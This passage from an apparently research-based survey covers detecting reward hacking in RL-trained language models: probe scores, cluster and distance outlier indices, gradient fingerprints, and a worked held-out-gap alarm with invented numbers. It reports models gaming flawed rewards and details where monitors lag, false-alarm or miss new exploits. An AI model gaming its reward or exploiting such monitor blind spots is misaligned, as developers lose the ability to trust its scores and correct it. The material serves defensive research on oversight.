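The combined score signaled falling quality 24 steps late. Only the two least specific signals clearly preceded the gold peak. A model that learns to program well should also get better at judging correctness and predicting test results, so an alarm based on those two signals would probably go off in healthy runs.

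The combined score is better evidence of a coming rise in hacking, because it adds to what the current hack rate reveals. The researchers grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures and recorded the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Probe score | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now 5–15% | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
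| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints with a high probe score but almost no visible hacking went on to hack more than checkpoints with a low score and a hack rate already at 15–30%. This comparison controls for the current hack rate but not for the training step. If the high-scoring checkpoints came from later in training, time alone could explain part of the difference. Tests of ensemble spread have the same problem.

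The probe score can stay high after a model has mostly stopped hacking. At step 180, the researchers switched one copy of the model to the gold reward. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the probe score stayed near 0.73, which would have been a false alarm about current behaviour. The score was still informative about the model's vulnerability, because when the researchers restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, frequent hacking returned in 22 steps instead of 164.

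The researchers also looked for the same three abilities in the model's internal activations, where each appeared four to seven steps earlier than in its answers. Awareness of the loophole, for instance, appeared at step 96 instead of step 103. But they found the relevant directions in the activations using labelled answers from step 200, when hacking was already common, so the directions would not be available during a first run. They could give an early warning only in a later run, and only if they still had the same meaning there.

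The probes don't need a second metric to grade new outputs, but they still depend on a gold evaluator, which the researchers used to identify the known exploits in the fixed set. Where the gold tests are easy to run, a developer could run them on the model's new solutions instead. The probes would be more useful where a gold evaluation is impractical to repeat, provided that someone already has examples of the exploit.

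### Outliers and clusters among the outputs

Other detectors check whether outputs have become unusual. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each response into a representation that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards as much of the rest as possible. Most of the responses that GPT-4 flagged as overoptimized, such as repetitive or overly cautious ones, were far from the original model's responses in that representation.

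Their Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures this distance. It groups the trained model's outputs into clusters and finds the distance dᵢ from the centre of each cluster to the nearest output of the original model. With nᵢ for the number of outputs in cluster i, the index is

CSI = Σ nᵢdᵢ.

In an invented example, 180 ordinary outputs each have a distance of 0.5 and 20 strange ones each have a distance of 8. The index is 90 + 160 = 250, so the strange outputs account for most of it even though they are only a tenth of the sample. Because the index is a sum, a developer has to use the same number of outputs each time.

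In a run against an ordinary reward model on a dataset of helpful dialogue, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues interpret the jump as timely detection because outliers appeared at the same time, but they calculate the index from the same representation in which the outliers appeared, so the two are not independent. That run had no gold score to show when quality began to fall, and they acknowledge that the method has some latency. The index also depends on the bottleneck, since outliers in other reward models were only weakly related to overoptimized responses. A developer who trains against an ordinary reward model therefore has to build a second one with a bottleneck for monitoring.

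A later paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), replaces the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an output lies from the original model's outputs relative to their usual variation in each direction. It again finds that hacked responses are outliers. But distance alone only measures change, and it also grows when a model learns to write better answers than the original.

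*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) sorts responses into two clusters by their gradients, which describe how training on each response would change the model. The clusters have no labels, so a strong language model judges which one contains fewer hacks. The judge's estimates of the share of clean responses did not fully match the true shares, but it ranked the two clusters correctly at every step tested. Ranking two groups is easier than grading single responses, so a judge that makes substantial errors might still be useful. The number of clusters also grew during training, from roughly two at step 10 to three at step 25, so a detector with a fixed number of clusters could miss a new kind of exploit.

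Developers can also test the evaluator itself, as in the test of a medical rubric with the edited clinical answers. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) use evaluator stress tests to detect proxy gaming. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, their work covers systems other than language models and a method that trains directly on preferences, but does not test rubric-based training.

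### A worked alarm on the held-out gap

A developer with a second judge but no probes or special reward model can still set an alarm on the held-out gap. The numbers in this example are invented. The training judge scores responses from 0 to 100, a held-out judge scores them from 1 to 10, and both grade 200 new responses every 20 steps.

Before training, both judges grade 20,000 responses from the starting model. This gives precise baseline averages, 52 and 5.8, and puts the scores on a common scale. Among these ordinary responses, each extra point from the training judge goes with 0.05 extra points from the held-out judge. If that relationship continues to hold, a gain of 20 points during training should come with a held-out gain of 1. The gap is the expected held-out gain minus the actual one:

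gap = 0.05 × (training score − 52) − (held-out score − 5.8)

Suppose the model starts to exploit the training judge at step 200 and the held-out judge is accurate on average. Without noise, the scores are:

| Step | Gain, training judge | Expected held-out gain | Actual held-out gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 220 | 22 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| 240 | 24 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 0.06 |
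| 260 | 26 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| 280 | 28 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 30 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 320 | 32 | 1.60 | 1.18 | 0.42 |

Quality starts to fall after step 300, so the developer has 100 steps between the start of exploitation and the start of the decline.

Noise eliminates most of that lead time. If the gap for a single response has a standard deviation of 1.4, the average over 200 responses has a standard error of 1.4/√200, or about 0.10. The gap would reach a threshold of two standard errors, 0.20, at step 280 on average. But a healthy run of 600 steps, with 30 checkpoints, would have a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of three standard errors, 0.30, cuts that chance to 4%, but the gap doesn't reach it until step 300, which leaves no lead time.

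Averaging the last five checkpoints lowers the standard error to 0.045 and the threshold to about 0.13. The average lags because it includes older, smaller gaps. It is 0.08 at step 280 and 0.14 at step 300, so the alarm still goes off at step 300. In this case, the lower threshold and the delay cancel out. If the gap had jumped from 0 to 0.40 at one checkpoint, the unsmoothed alarm would usually have gone off immediately and the smoothed one 20 steps later.

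Grading more responses does buy time:

| Responses per checkpoint | Standard error | Threshold | Typical alarm | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.30 | step 300 | 0 steps |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.15 | step 280 | 20 steps |
| 3,200 | 0.025 | 0.075 | step 260 | 40 steps |

Sixteen times as much grading gives a lead of 40 steps. Recovering the rest of the 100 steps would be harder because the gap is tiny when exploitation begins.

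The alarm is also sensitive to the estimated slope. If the true slope is 0.045 instead of 0.05, a healthy run with a training-judge gain of 30 points has a gap of 0.15, which is half the original threshold and equal to the threshold for 800 responses. A healthy run can also reach a limit on quality while the training judge's score keeps rising. Nothing has got worse, but the gap then grows by 0.10 per checkpoint and crosses the original threshold in three.

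A shared error delays the alarm, as a higher threshold would. If the exploit also raises the held-out judge's scores enough to make up half of the missing gain, every gap in the table is halved. With 200 responses per checkpoint, the gap is then 0.28 at step 340 and crosses the threshold at step 360, 60 steps after quality started to fall.
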